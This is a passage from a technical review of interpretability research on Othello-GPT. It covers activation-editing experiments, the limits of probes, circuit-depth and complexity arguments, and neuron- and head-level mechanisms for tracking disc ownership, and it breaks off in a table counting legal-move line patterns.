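Later studies did succeed with edits at a single layer, in networks the researchers had trained themselves. Hazineh and colleagues took two possible moves from the same position, ran the network on one, and edited its activations to match the board after the other. Edits in the middle layers made the predictions resemble those for the other move. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were close to their most accurate there. Baldwin got nearly perfect predictions in individual examples by making one addition to the activations at one layer, after some tuning of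 the addition's strength.

Brodjian and colleagues measured single-layer edits over 1,000 cases. Their linear edit is the smallest change that makes the probe read the altered board on all 64 squares, which corrects for overlap between directions. They then varied its strength. They score the result only on squares where the edit changes whether a move is legal:

$$\text{edit index} = \frac{d_{\text{real}} - d_{\text{edited}}}{d_{\text{real}} + d_{\text{edited}}}$$

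The two distances measure how far the prediction is from the legal moves on the real board and on the edited one. The index is −1 if the prediction still matches the real board and +1 if it matches the edited one. The linear edit scored +0.82, meaning the prediction was about ten times closer to the edited board than to the real one. The edit worked best after layers 3 and 4 and failed from layer 5 onwards.

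A further experiment, in which Brodjian and colleagues prevented the later layers from reading earlier moves, suggests why. The network's prediction loss, normally about 2.03, rose by only 0.013 when they did this from layer 6 onwards, but by more than 0.25 when they started at layer 4 or earlier. By the middle of the network, then, the latest move's position in the sequence already holds most of the information needed to predict the next move, and the last layers turn this into a prediction. If researchers edit the board too early, the network is still collecting information that contradicts the edit, and if they edit it too late, the network has already used the original board.

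Overwriting the whole residual stream is a harder test than pushing it in one direction, because it discards everything else the stream contained at that position. Baldwin replaced the stream with 512 numbers, which he produced by running the linear probe in reverse on a complete board from a different game. Across about 28,000 attempts, the predictions followed the new board best after layers 3 and 4. Brodjian and colleagues, who identified the same layers, instead trained a small network to produce activations from a board, and scored +0.81 at layer 4.

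These results make it unlikely that another source in the stream normally dominates at that stage of the game. They are weaker evidence that the later layers use only the board, because a network trained to produce activations from boards can also write anything else the board predicts, including partly computed legal moves. Overwriting also reduced the error over all moves by only 62%, so something was still missing.

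The worry about overpowering is more serious late in the game. Hazineh and colleagues found that their single-layer edits worked mostly in the early game, and suggest that the network may later rely on surface statistics because fewer continuations remain. Yet Nanda and colleagues, who edited every layer, still got very low errors after move 30. A possible explanation for both results is that the network has other routes to the legal moves by then, which a single edit leaves intact and repeated edits override. The two studies used different networks and measures, so this is uncertain, but it is supported by Nanda and colleagues' finding that late in the game the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board.

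### Accurate probes that give no control

If any direction that a probe could read also controlled the output, successful edits would reveal little about how the network works. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by training the same architecture on simpler versions of Othello. In some versions, players could place a disc next to any of their own discs. In others, discs never flipped. Probe skill in the table is the share of a simple baseline's errors that the linear probe avoids, and the last three columns give the edit index:

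| Rules | Probe skill | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Play next to own disc, flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Play next to own disc, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The probes are accurate in every version, but edits made with them work well only in standard Othello. In the last version, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so each square always gets the same colour of disc and the network doesn't need to represent colour separately. The edits therefore work in standard Othello because of something about how that network makes its predictions.

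A failed edit is harder to interpret. In the third version, legal moves still depend on the colours of the discs, so the network must use them somehow. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted their overwriting method to a single point in the game, its score there rose from −0.03 to +0.86. So the network could respond to an edited board, and the other edits failed because they had not changed the activations in the right way.

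Baldwin found similar limits when editing other properties. Probes could read whose turn it was with over 99% accuracy, and reversing the encoded turn in an early layer made the network rebuild the board with the owners swapped. But the rebuilt board contained mistakes, and in one example two illegal moves got as much probability as the legal ones. Baldwin also trained a network on games in which each player favoured one corner. A probe could identify the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but no edit fully reversed the preference. The attempts disturbed the encoded board, which later layers restored. Much of the probe's accuracy probably came from the board itself, since a similar probe reached 93% on a network that had never trained on biased players' games.

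Experiments on chess suggest that the effect of an edit depends on its direction as well as its size. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) found that adding a random vector of the same length as the probe's vector left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, while adding one in the probe's direction almost always changed it. Edits based on sparse autoencoders barely did better than no edit. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) conclude that the strength of an edit should shrink exponentially as the list of moves gets longer.

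In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) propose editing activations without a probe, because a probe's directions may not match those the network uses to make predictions. Their method changes a language model's activations until a chosen continuation becomes more likely. This may give better control, but it could not replace the Othello test, because an edit designed to produce certain moves would produce them whether or not the network normally computes them from an internal board.

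### Networks trained on two sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues used edits to study how one network handles two games. They trained each network on 20 million games of ordinary Othello and 20 million of a variant. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of an outflanked row flip. In another, DelFlank, players can move next to any of their own discs, and they remove outflanked discs from the board.

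The researchers trained separate probes for each game, then used the probes from one game to edit the board in the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probes, so the network seems to encode both boards in largely the same way. For NoMidFlip this is expected because the two sets of probe directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For DelFlank the similarity was only about 0.67. That makes the result more interesting but also more open to doubt, because a large push at all eight layers may work even if the direction is only partly correct.

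A third variant, Iago, keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles which token stands for which square. The probe directions for Othello and Iago looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. Chawla and colleagues then rotated one set of directions as a whole to match the other as closely as possible, which preserves the angles within the set. Similarity rose to 0.98, but random directions reached 0.68 after the same procedure, since a rotation in 512 dimensions can be adjusted in many ways.

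They therefore ran a more demanding test. They fitted one rotation to activations from all layers, gave the network new games of ordinary Othello, and rotated its activations at a single layer. At every layer except the last, this made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its score on those moves was −2.9, far worse than the 0 for uniform guessing. The network had evidently learned the same structure for both games, even though the tokens had nothing in common.

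A code shared between ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip creates a problem when a list of moves is legal in both games but leads to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the games mainly to the MLP in layer 3 and one attention head in layer 4. Before any edit, 48% of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of the games went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering these components, together with the MLP in layer 4, raised that share to 68% or cut it to 1%, depending on the direction of steering.

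In a related experiment, the researchers added a direction representing "this is NoMidFlip" at layer 4. The network predicted more NoMidFlip moves, but the NoMidFlip board decoded by the probes hardly changed, even on squares whose state differs between the two games. A signal other than the encoded board therefore helps determine this network's predicted moves, although editing the board also changes them. A network trained only on Othello does not need this signal, but the result shows that successful board edits do not rule out other influences on the output.

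## What a network of fixed depth can compute

Othello-GPT's architecture excludes the most obvious way to get from the list of moves to the board. A person replaying a game updates the board after every move:

$$B_t = F(B_{t-1}, m_t)$$

A person tracking an Othello game computes each board from the previous one, $B_t = F(B_{t-1}, m_t)$, where $B_t$ is the board after move $t$, $m_t$ is the move, and $F$ is the rule for placing a disc and flipping the outflanked ones. By move 59, the person has applied $F$ 59 times in sequence. Othello-GPT runs each of its 8 layers once per prediction. Only attention carries information between moves in the input sequence, so a chain of consequences can pass from one move to another at most 8 times.

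### Why one flip routine is not enough

A commenter on Lin and colleagues' report used this limit to argue that the network cannot rely on a single component to compute which discs each move flips. In the game C5, C4, C3, Black's move at C3 flips D4 only because White's move at C4 had just turned it white. Suppose this component is in layer 3. At C4's position, it computes that D4 is now white and adds this to the residual stream at the end of the layer. At C3's position, the component needs that result, but attention in layer 3 can only read C4's stream as it was before the layer ran. Layer 4 can read the updated stream, but by then the component in layer 3 has already run at C3's position.

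The network could have another copy of the routine in layer 4, and another in layer 5. Layers don't share weights, so training would have to produce each copy separately. Even then, 8 copies could follow a chain of at most 8 dependent moves. Many moves affect separate parts of the board, so the longest chain in a real game is probably shorter than the game, but it could still be longer than 8.

Any result the network uses from earlier positions must therefore be only partly computed. The commenter suggests that in Othello-GPT, this partial result is a board worked out by rules of thumb, which is probably right and which later layers can correct.

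### Shallow circuits that give exact answers

However, a shallow network doesn't always have to approximate. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how transformers can imitate machines with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Othello is such a machine if each state records the board and whose turn it is. They call a network a "shortcut" if it gives the same answers as the machine with far fewer layers than the machine takes steps. Such a shortcut can be perfectly correct, unlike the surface statistics that sceptics suspect language models of relying on.

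The simplest example is a light switch. A network can work out whether it is on after 100 instructions by counting the "toggle" instructions and checking whether the total is odd, which takes one layer. A memory that keeps only the latest value written to it is also easy. The owner of D4 works like this, since the disc belongs to whoever last placed or flipped it. If the moves that flipped D4 were already marked, the network could find the latest one with a single attention step. But whether a move flips D4 depends on the board at the time, which makes those moves difficult to identify.

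Liu and colleagues prove that a shortcut exists for every finite machine. It combines the moves before applying them to a board. Each move is a function that turns any board into another, so a network can merge moves 1 and 2 into one function, 3 and 4 into another, and then merge the results in pairs. Six rounds of merging cover 64 moves and would fit into 8 layers. But the network in their proof must grow with the number of states, and 64 squares with three possible contents allow up to $3^{64}$ boards, or about $10^{30}$, while Othello-GPT's residual stream has 512 numbers. Depth alone therefore doesn't rule out this method, but Othello-GPT could use it only if there were a compact way to describe what a sequence of moves does to any board.

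Handling several moves in each layer by brute force is no better. Each of the eight layers would have to cover seven or eight moves, and there are $60^7$, or almost 3 trillion, possible lists of seven squares, although most are illegal.

Transformers find shortcuts in practice. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 steps. On every machine, the best of 20 training runs reached over 99% accuracy, although training was unstable. The solutions often failed on unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on the light switch did worse on sequences whose number of toggles was rare in training, probably because it had learned which totals were odd only for those it had seen. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences, while a recurrent network, which updates a stored state at every step, remained 100% accurate.

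A shortcut that looks correct can therefore depend on intermediate quantities that the training data only partly cover. Most of the tests described so far would not detect this in Othello-GPT. Leaving out C5 openings barely changes the kind of position that arises later, and edits that produce unreachable boards test how the network gets from the board to the moves, not how it computed the board.

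Liu and colleagues avoided these failures by training transformers to output intermediate states and use them as input for later steps, which makes the computation serial. Othello-GPT cannot do this because it has no tokens for board states.

### What complexity theory adds

We can learn more about which machines have very shallow shortcuts from complexity theory, which groups problems by the circuits that can solve them. TC<sup>0</sup> contains problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, as long as the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits can have gates that turn on when at least $k$ of their inputs are on. NC<sup>1</sup> allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but limits each gate to two inputs. Every problem in TC<sup>0</sup>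 is also in NC<sup>1</sup>, and most researchers believe that NC<sup>1</sup> contains some problems that TC<sup>0</sup> does not.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) build on an earlier proof that transformers with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. They show that tracking a chess position is among the hardest problems in NC<sup>1</sup> if the notation gives only each move's starting and ending squares. Their proof starts from the problem of finding where the first of five balls ends up after a long list of swaps, which was already known to be among the hardest in NC<sup>1</sup>.

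Merrill and colleagues turn the puzzle into chess by lining up a black rook and four black queens on a8 to e8. Swapping the rook on a8 with the queen on c8 takes six black moves, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Anyone who can track the chess position can then solve the puzzle by finding the rook. If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the position in games of every length, unless its width grows impractically fast.

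The condition matters, but *M²RNN* (2026), for example, omits it when describing chess tracking as strictly beyond what transformers can express. A proof that the classes differ would have to rule out every TC<sup>0</sup> circuit. Similarly, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that a proof that P and NP differ would have to cover every possible set of neural-network weights.

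As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved that TC<sup>0</sup> differs from NC<sup>1</sup>, despite several AI-generated proofs in neighbouring areas. One of these proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. The other lower bounds that Aaronson (2026) celebrates in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* concern matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports a more closely related proof that a certain problem needs Boolean circuits that grow slightly faster than its input. Separating TC<sup>0</sup> from NC<sup>1</sup> would require a bound that grows faster than any polynomial, though only for circuits of fixed depth.

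Even a proof would not directly settle what Othello-GPT can do, because these results concern inputs of unlimited length and an Othello game has at most 60 moves. A big enough lookup table with very few layers could give the board after every possible game. The chess proof does not apply to Othello, because it relies on moving the same pieces for as long as necessary, and Othello discs never move.

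Experiments suggest that depth matters in practice even where the theory does not require it. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on puzzles similar to the ball swaps and measured how many layers they needed to reach 90% accuracy. This number rose with sequence length, even for one puzzle in TC<sup>0</sup>, which a circuit of fixed depth can solve. A recurrent network needed only one layer at any length.

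### Exact board tracking in 10 million chess games

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, compare architectures on a realistic version of the task. They trained models on 10 million human chess games to output the full state of the game after every move. The state has 75 parts, including the 64 squares, castling rights and move counters. Unlike Othello-GPT, these models receive the correct board as a training target.

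Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent models, called SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. They tested all four on new human games and on games of random legal moves, which follow the same rules but lead to unfamiliar positions. The table gives the percentage of states with all 75 parts correct:

| Layers | Model | Human games | Random games, cut to human lengths | Random games, full length |
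|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transformer | 26.7 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 | Recurrent | 41.2–52.0 | 19.4–26.5 | 4.1–5.7 |
| 2 | Transformer | 74.4 | 39.1 | 8.6 |
| 2 | Recurrent | 96.6–99.1 | 74.7–88.4 | 33.2–36.2 |
| 4 | Transformer | 99.86 | 92.5 | 59.5 |
| 4 | Recurrent | 99.85–99.94 | 94.4–98.1 | 56.9–70.9 |
| 6 | Transformer | 99.96 | 97.4 | 72.9 |
| 6 | Recurrent | 99.95–99.99 | 96.6–99.0 | 61.2–81.1 |

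The transformer is far behind with one or two layers but nearly catches up at six layers. This would be expected if the shallower models had too few serial steps, but the deeper models are also wider, growing from about 3 million to about 40 million parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Each result comes from a single training run.

The transformer's 97.4% is the most relevant result for Othello. The human games average 69 moves, counting each player's moves separately, so a six-layer transformer can track a chess position almost perfectly over more moves than an Othello game contains, even in random play. But it tracked only 77% of those random games without any errors.

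The models score almost perfectly on human games but lose accuracy in long random ones. Full-length random games average 328 moves, and the six-layer transformer's accuracy falls from 99.99% in the first 20 moves to 80% around move 170 and almost zero around move 410. The recurrent models can update their state serially but also break down eventually, so an architecture that allows a serial update does not guarantee that training will find a reliable one. Some of the errors are in the move counters rather than the board, and the transformer got all 64 squares right in 81% of states over these games.

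### When a list of rules counts as an algorithm

If Othello-GPT has to work in parallel, some of its apparent messiness may be unavoidable. A fast circuit for adding two numbers also consists of many small logical checks, none of which looks like an algorithm for addition. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so complexity theorists need a separate circuit for every size to represent an algorithm. These circuits could in principle have nothing in common, so theorists often require them to be "uniform", meaning that a single program can generate them all. A long list of rules can likewise express a compact algorithm if a short program can generate the list.

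A short program could print all the rules for legal moves in Othello. For every square, every direction and every distance of at least two that stays on the board, it would print: "if this square is empty, the square at that distance is mine and all squares between are yours, then moving here is legal". This gives 1,036 rules, or 960 without the four centre squares, which are never empty. A network that contained exactly these rules would be implementing one short procedure, even though it would look like a large collection of local checks.

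Othello-GPT plays on a board of one size, so the formal definition of uniformity does not apply to it directly. Some program exists to print any given finite list, so the relevant measure is how much shorter the program is than the list. The program's running time also needs a limit, because otherwise the code that generated the games and trained the network would count as a short description of every rule in the network, however irregular. Merrill and colleagues' results use a strict version of uniformity, in which the generating program may use only a tiny amount of memory.

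By this standard, the evidence so far counts against Othello-GPT, since Lin and colleagues found a rule for a few squares in one row that does not hold when shifted elsewhere on the board. A program that printed such rules would need many exceptions. But shifting a rule is not an entirely fair test, because squares near an edge behave differently from squares near the centre. A fairer test would compare squares that the symmetry of the starting position makes equivalent, such as the four squares where Black can open. In random games, the same things happen around each of these squares equally often, so any difference between their rules must come from chance in training.

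The architecture also does little to favor regular rules. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in the move list, but nothing makes it treat different squares alike. Even if it learned one general pattern, it would need to check every square for it within the same pass, which may take no fewer resources than learning separate rules.

Still, the limit on depth does not force the rules to be irregular. Instead of waiting for a finished board, each layer $l$ could apply the ordinary update at all positions at once, using the previous layer's estimates:

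$$B_t^{(l+1)} = F\left(B_{t-1}^{(l)}, m_t\right)$$

Each layer would then add one more move to the run of boards guaranteed to be correct. Later boards would be correct wherever errors in the earlier estimates did not affect them. One layer has 2,048 neurons, in principle enough to assign one to each of the 960 line patterns and flip the discs that pattern outflanks. It is unclear how accurate 8 rounds of this would be late in a game, but the procedure is compact, treats all squares alike and does not require a finished board from an earlier position. Theory therefore rules out an exact move-by-move update in a single pass, but it does not determine whether training produces a repeated general routine, separate rules for each square, or a mixture of the two.

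## How the model works out whose disc is on each square

Researchers have to trace the computation through individual attention heads and neurons to find out which kind of procedure the model learned. Lin, Schonbrun, Karvonen and Rager tried this for Othello-GPT in a 2024 interim report, in which they proposed the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis as their best guess.

Their method uses linear probes. The residual stream is a running total, so a probe's score for the stream is the sum of its scores for the separate additions. A researcher can therefore split the score for, say, "C4 is mine" into a contribution from each head and each neuron, then look for what made the largest contributor fire.

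### Empty or occupied

Working out which squares are occupied is the easy half of the task. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which proposes baselines for judging probes, measures how far this half alone can go. It trains classifiers on simple facts about the move list, without using Othello-GPT's activations and without working out any flips:

| Information available | All squares correct | Occupied squares correct |
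|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 62% | 40% |
| Also the latest four moves | 66% | 47% |
| Also who filled the square, and when | 81% | 65% |
| Othello-GPT's activations (linear probe) | 99% | – |

The third classifier's input is in effect the board as it would look if discs never flipped. The classifier still gets about a third of the discs wrong, and the network can get those right only by tracking flips in some way.

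Nanda and colleagues found that the network works out which squares are occupied almost entirely in its first attention layer. Each head $h$ reads an earlier move $m$, compresses its vector $E(m)$ with one matrix and writes the result back with another:

$$\text{played}_h(m) = E(m)\, V_h\, O_h$$

They compared this with the probe's direction for "square $m$ is empty". If the heads' output encodes that a move has taken place, the two directions should be opposite, with a cosine similarity of −1. The average over the 60 squares was −0.86. This calculation uses only the network's weights, so it does not depend on a choice of games. In actual games, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% just after it.

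A working note that accompanies Lin and colleagues' report, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, describes how the model tracks which squares have been filled. The model doesn't need attention to find the latest move, since that move's token is already at the current position. For each of the 60 squares, one neuron in layer 0 fires when a player has just filled that square and marks it as not empty. The token's own vector already carries this information, so the neurons look redundant, and the note suggests that the network has spare capacity. For earlier moves, head 2 attends to the move one turn ago and head 3 to the move two turns ago. Heads 0 and 7 attend to all the moves an odd number of turns back, and head 6 to those an even number back. The note only conjectures that these three heads cover the rest of the game, but Nanda and colleagues independently found the same division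 of the heads between the two players' moves.

This part of the network is a collection of local rules only in a weak sense. It has a separate neuron for each square, but all 60 neurons do the same job and the same few attention heads cover the whole board, so one sentence is enough to describe how it works.

### A rule for one column

Working out who owns a disc is harder. A second working note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, starts from the position after the sixth move of one game. This note and the other neuron studies below number the columns from 0 to 7 instead of 1 to 8, so the four starting discs are on D3, D4, E3 and E4. At the end of layer 0, the probe gives C4 roughly equal chances of being "mine" and "yours". By the end of layer 1, the probe correctly classifies it as "yours".

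Most of the change comes from the layer's MLP, which lowers the score for "C4 is mine" by 0.77, while attention raises it by 0.19. A few neurons make especially large contributions, including L1N421 (neuron 421 in layer 1). When it fires, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 away from "mine" and towards "yours". Its inputs trace back to signals that a player has just filled A4, including the output of the layer 0 neuron that detects moves to A4.

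A4 is on the top edge of the board, and the other three squares lie directly below it. A disc placed there can outflank discs in the column below, and any disc that has just flipped counts as "yours" from the point of view of the player who moves next. So "after A4, mark the column below as yours" is a reasonable guess, but it can be wrong because the move may instead outflank discs along row A or a diagonal.

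The note checks the guess against 50 games. In 13 of them, B4 or C4 was not "yours" after the move to A4. At least one of the two squares was empty in 6 of these 13, and those were the only games in which L1N421 did not fire. In the other 7, both squares were occupied but at least one was "mine", and the neuron still fired. All 50 games therefore fit the rule that if a player has just filled A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

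Suppose Black has just played A4, so that Black's discs are now "yours". Here are three ways the column below it could look:

| | Rule right | Rule wrong | Rule silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 before → after | white → black | black → black | empty → empty |
| C4 before → after | white → black | white → white | white → white |
| D4 before → after | black → black | black → black | black → black |
| True labels (B4, C4, D4) | yours, yours, yours | yours, mine, yours | empty, mine, yours |
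| L1N421 | fires | fires | silent |

In the second case, Black's own disc on B4 is next to A4, so the move outflanks nothing in this column and must have been legal because of another line. L1N421 still wrongly pushes C4 towards "yours". If players filled A4 in all 50 games, the neuron fired in 44 of them and was wrong about B4 or C4 in 7 of those, or about one in six.

L1N421 follows the rules of Othello less closely than Cao and colleagues' description suggests. They describe a circuit for the flanking rule, in which a neuron fires after a flanking move and flips the opponent's discs on the internal board. L1N421 does fire after flanking moves, since every legal move flanks something, but it fires whether or not the move to A4 flanks anything in column 4.

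### How the network checks B4

The model uses a double negative to detect that B4 is occupied. When L0N377, a neuron in layer 0, fires, it suppresses L1N421. Three attention heads in layer 0 (heads 1, 4 and 5) attend to the earlier moves. If B4 is among them, the heads send L0N377 a strong negative signal that keeps it from firing, so L1N421 can fire.

If B4 is empty, the heads find no such move, and L0N377 fires. Its signal outweighs the one from the neuron that detects A4, so L1N421 stays off. Across the 50 games, L0N377 fired in the five where A4 was played before B4 and in no others. L1N421 also stayed off in a sixth game, where the empty square was C4. A similar check presumably exists for C4, but the case study did not look for it.

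Other parts of the trace are also missing. In the original example, the largest input to L1N421 came from the layer 0 attention heads, spread about equally among them. The case study includes no attempt to interpret this input. The neuron supplied about 37% of the change in the reading of C4, and about 60% of its activation came from the signals that A4 had just been filled. Multiplying the two gives the note's estimate that the rule explains 20–25% of the change. Two more neurons, which also push squares in the column below A4 towards "yours", provided another 30% of the MLP's contribution.

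### Errors that later layers correct

In all seven games where L1N421 fired wrongly, the network still arrived at the right owner. In one of them, B4 and C4 were both "mine" after the move to A4. The probe's output for both squares was "yours" after layer 2, uncertain after layer 3, and correctly "mine" after layer 4. In the other six games, the output was correct by layer 1 in one game, by layer 3 in four and by layer 4 in one.

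The note takes this as a sign that the misfire delays the right answer. That is plausible, but L1N421 cannot be the only cause, because in two of the seven games the probe already classified one of the squares as "yours" after layer 0, before L1N421 had run. Nobody has traced the components that make the corrections.

Lin and colleagues see the same pattern across the whole board. When they applied a probe trained on layer 6 to every layer, its estimates for individual squares often rose and fell between layers 0 and 4, and mostly settled around layer 5. One would expect this if the model used many rules that are each usually right, with some cancelling the mistakes of others. They acknowledge that the probe might misread earlier layers, but Nanda and colleagues found that probes trained separately on different layers point in similar directions. The accuracy of these separate probes also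 improves steadily over these layers.

The changing estimates are only weak evidence for separate rules, because a general flipping routine repeated in every layer would also make early mistakes and correct them later.

Lin and colleagues' stronger argument is that the rule for A4 does not hold when shifted elsewhere on the board. A fairer test would compare A4 with D7, E0 and H3, the squares equivalent to it by symmetry. If the network has a matching neuron for each of them, the rules are more regular than they look, but Lin and colleagues do not report this comparison.

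### Copying the previous owner

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, Maar (2025) found a mechanism that covers the whole board. Building on the finding by Hazineh and colleagues that some attention heads attend only to one player's moves, Maar found that most heads do this. The attention these heads give to each earlier move hardly varies from game to game and usually decreases with distance.

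Maar proposes that these heads copy each disc's owner from earlier positions in the move list. The players swap roles after every move, so a disc that was "mine" one move ago is "yours" now, unless the latest move flipped it. Heads that read positions an odd number of moves back must therefore reverse the label, while heads that read an even number back can keep it. In simplified form, if $b_t(s)$ is +1 when the network's estimate for square $s$ after move $t$ is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours", the attention layer computes something like

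$$\tilde{b}_t(s) = \sum_{k \geq 1} (-1)^k\, a_k\, c_{t-k}(s)\, b_{t-k}(s)$$

Here $a_k$ is the attention to the position $k$ moves back, and $c_{t-k}(s)$ is larger if the move at that position flipped the disc on $s$. This increase comes from the "flipped" direction that Nanda and colleagues found, which the heads convert into a strong signal about the owner. A disc belongs to whoever last placed or flipped it, so a sum dominated by the latest flip will usually give the right owner.

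In one of Maar's examples, Black flips D3 to black at move 16, but the network's estimate at move 18 wrongly has D3 as white. White plays move 19, so Black is next and a black disc counts as "mine". The estimate from move 18 counts towards "yours", but the flip at move 16 counts towards "mine" with a larger weight. After the attention in layer 1, the probe therefore reads D3 as "mine", which was correct just before move 19. Move 19 flips D3 to white, and the MLP in the same layer changes the reading to "yours".

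Attention thus supplies the square's owner from before the latest move, and the MLP applies the latest flip. This mechanism looks much more like a general update of the board than L1N421 does. It also avoids the limit on depth by using unfinished estimates from the previous layer and correcting their errors with information from about ten earlier moves.

To measure how much of the attention layers' behaviour the mechanism captures, Maar ran them on a residual stream reduced to the "mine", "yours" and "flipped" directions and the average stream. For occupied squares, a probe read the same owner from this output as from the real attention output 81.8% of the time. With the "flipped" direction alone, the two matched 76.8% of the time. The match was as high as 97% for certain squares, layers and points in the game. Guessing between the two possible owners would match about half the time, and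 Maar calls the mechanism a rough approximation.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, an earlier study of a much smaller Othello network (six layers, 1.2 million parameters), found a similar division of labour. In one position, one head in layer 2 copied a disc's owner from two moves earlier, while another took three discs from the move before and reversed their labels. The MLP in layer 1 had already detected that the latest move flipped a disc, by combining three moves that lay in a line. The study presents these as single cases, and the three main sources it traced account for only a small part of the signal they feed. Still, the agreement between two separately trained networks makes it less likely that Maar's mechanism is peculiar to one of them.

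### The search for flipping neurons

In Maar's mechanism, the MLPs flip the discs, so they are the place to look for either a general flipping procedure or a set of separate rules. In the D3 example, a single neuron, L1N1411, was responsible for the flip. Its weights suggest that it fires when a player places a disc on F5, G6 or H7 and outflanks a diagonal row of discs that ends at C2. Maar had seen several neurons with this kind of pattern and suspected that such neurons did all the flipping.

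To test this, Maar wrote down a rule for every combination of an end disc, a direction and a number of discs to flip. Maar counted a neuron as following a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For individual moves, Maar then left the neurons whose rules applied unchanged and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If the theory was right, the network should still have registered the correct flips.

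It did no better than when Maar replaced all the neurons, except in later layers, where so many neurons counted as following a rule that much of the layer was left intact. Maar considers this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but adds that the code may contain a bug, since only the L1N1411 example was checked thoroughly.

The result is evidence against a version of the bag of heuristics in which each flip has its own neuron that detects exactly the right line of discs. It is weaker evidence against the version that L1N421 suggests. That neuron doesn't test who owned the discs in the column or whether another disc closes off the row, so it doesn't match any of the rules that Maar wrote down. It also contributes only part of the total effect on any square. If the network adds up many rough rules like this, keeping only the neurons that match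 an exact rule would remove most of what it needs, and the experiment would fail as it did. The experiment would also fail if the flips came from a computation spread over many neurons, with no readable rule in any of them.

### What a complete account would need

Of the 10,240 neurons in layers 0 to 4, L1N421 is the only one that Lin and colleagues present as a worked-out rule about ownership, and even there the check on C4 and the largest input remain unexplained. They found it by following one conspicuous change in one game, a method that is good for finding a clear example but gives little evidence of how typical it is. The neuron shows that Othello-GPT uses at least one rough, local rule to work out who owns a disc. That the model determines ownership mostly through such rules is still a conjecture, as stated in the case study.

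The best evidence on how typical it is comes from *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, a follow-up by a team that includes Karvonen and Rager. For every neuron, the team trained a decision tree to predict how strongly it fires from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. The neurons that the trees describe well are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the network turns the board into legal moves. The layers that compute the board seem to work in a more distributed way. L1N421's rule needs only three questions, so if most neurons in the early layers followed rules that simple, the trees should have described many of them well. The team treats Maar's copying mechanism as something its rules do not cover.

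Knowing when a neuron fires is also not enough to know what it does. The follow-up looked at the four neurons that best matched the condition "the latest move flipped G2". Two marked G2 as "yours", as expected, but the other two did something else related to G2.

A complete account would therefore have to specify what triggers each rule and what the rule writes, and combine the rules with the copying done by attention. The decisive test would be to replace the first five layers with that description and see whether the right board still appears. Lin and colleagues planned something close to this, rebuilding Othello-GPT by hand from the rules they discovered. The no-flip baseline, a classifier that ignores flips, gets 81% of squares right, while the network's own board gets 99%, so a partly successful set of rules could be scored by how much of that gap it closes. Another test is whether the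 rules reproduce the network's mistakes, especially late in the game, where the encoded board is least accurate.

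## How the model turns the board into legal moves

Researchers have traced the second half of the computation, from the board to the legal moves, much more fully than the first. The second half is also an easier problem, because the network no longer has to consider the history of the game.

### Counting the patterns

Write $d$ for one of the eight directions from a square $s$, and $k$ for the distance from $s$ to the player's own disc at the far end of the outflanked row. The rule for legal moves is then

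$$\text{legal}(s) = \text{empty}(s) \wedge \bigvee_{d}\ \bigvee_{k \geq 2} \Big[ \text{mine}(s+kd) \wedge \bigwedge_{j=1}^{k-1} \text{yours}(s+jd) \Big]$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Each combination of a square, a direction and a distance is one line pattern.

If $n$ squares lie beyond $s$ in some direction, the player's own disc can be anywhere from 2 to $n$ squares away. That gives $n-1$ patterns, or none if $s$ is on the edge and $n$ is 0. A corner has seven squares beyond it in each of three directions, so it has 3 × 6 = 18 patterns. Counting every square in this way gives totals that depend only on the distance from the edge:

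| Squares | Number of squares | Patterns for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 4 | 18 | 72 |
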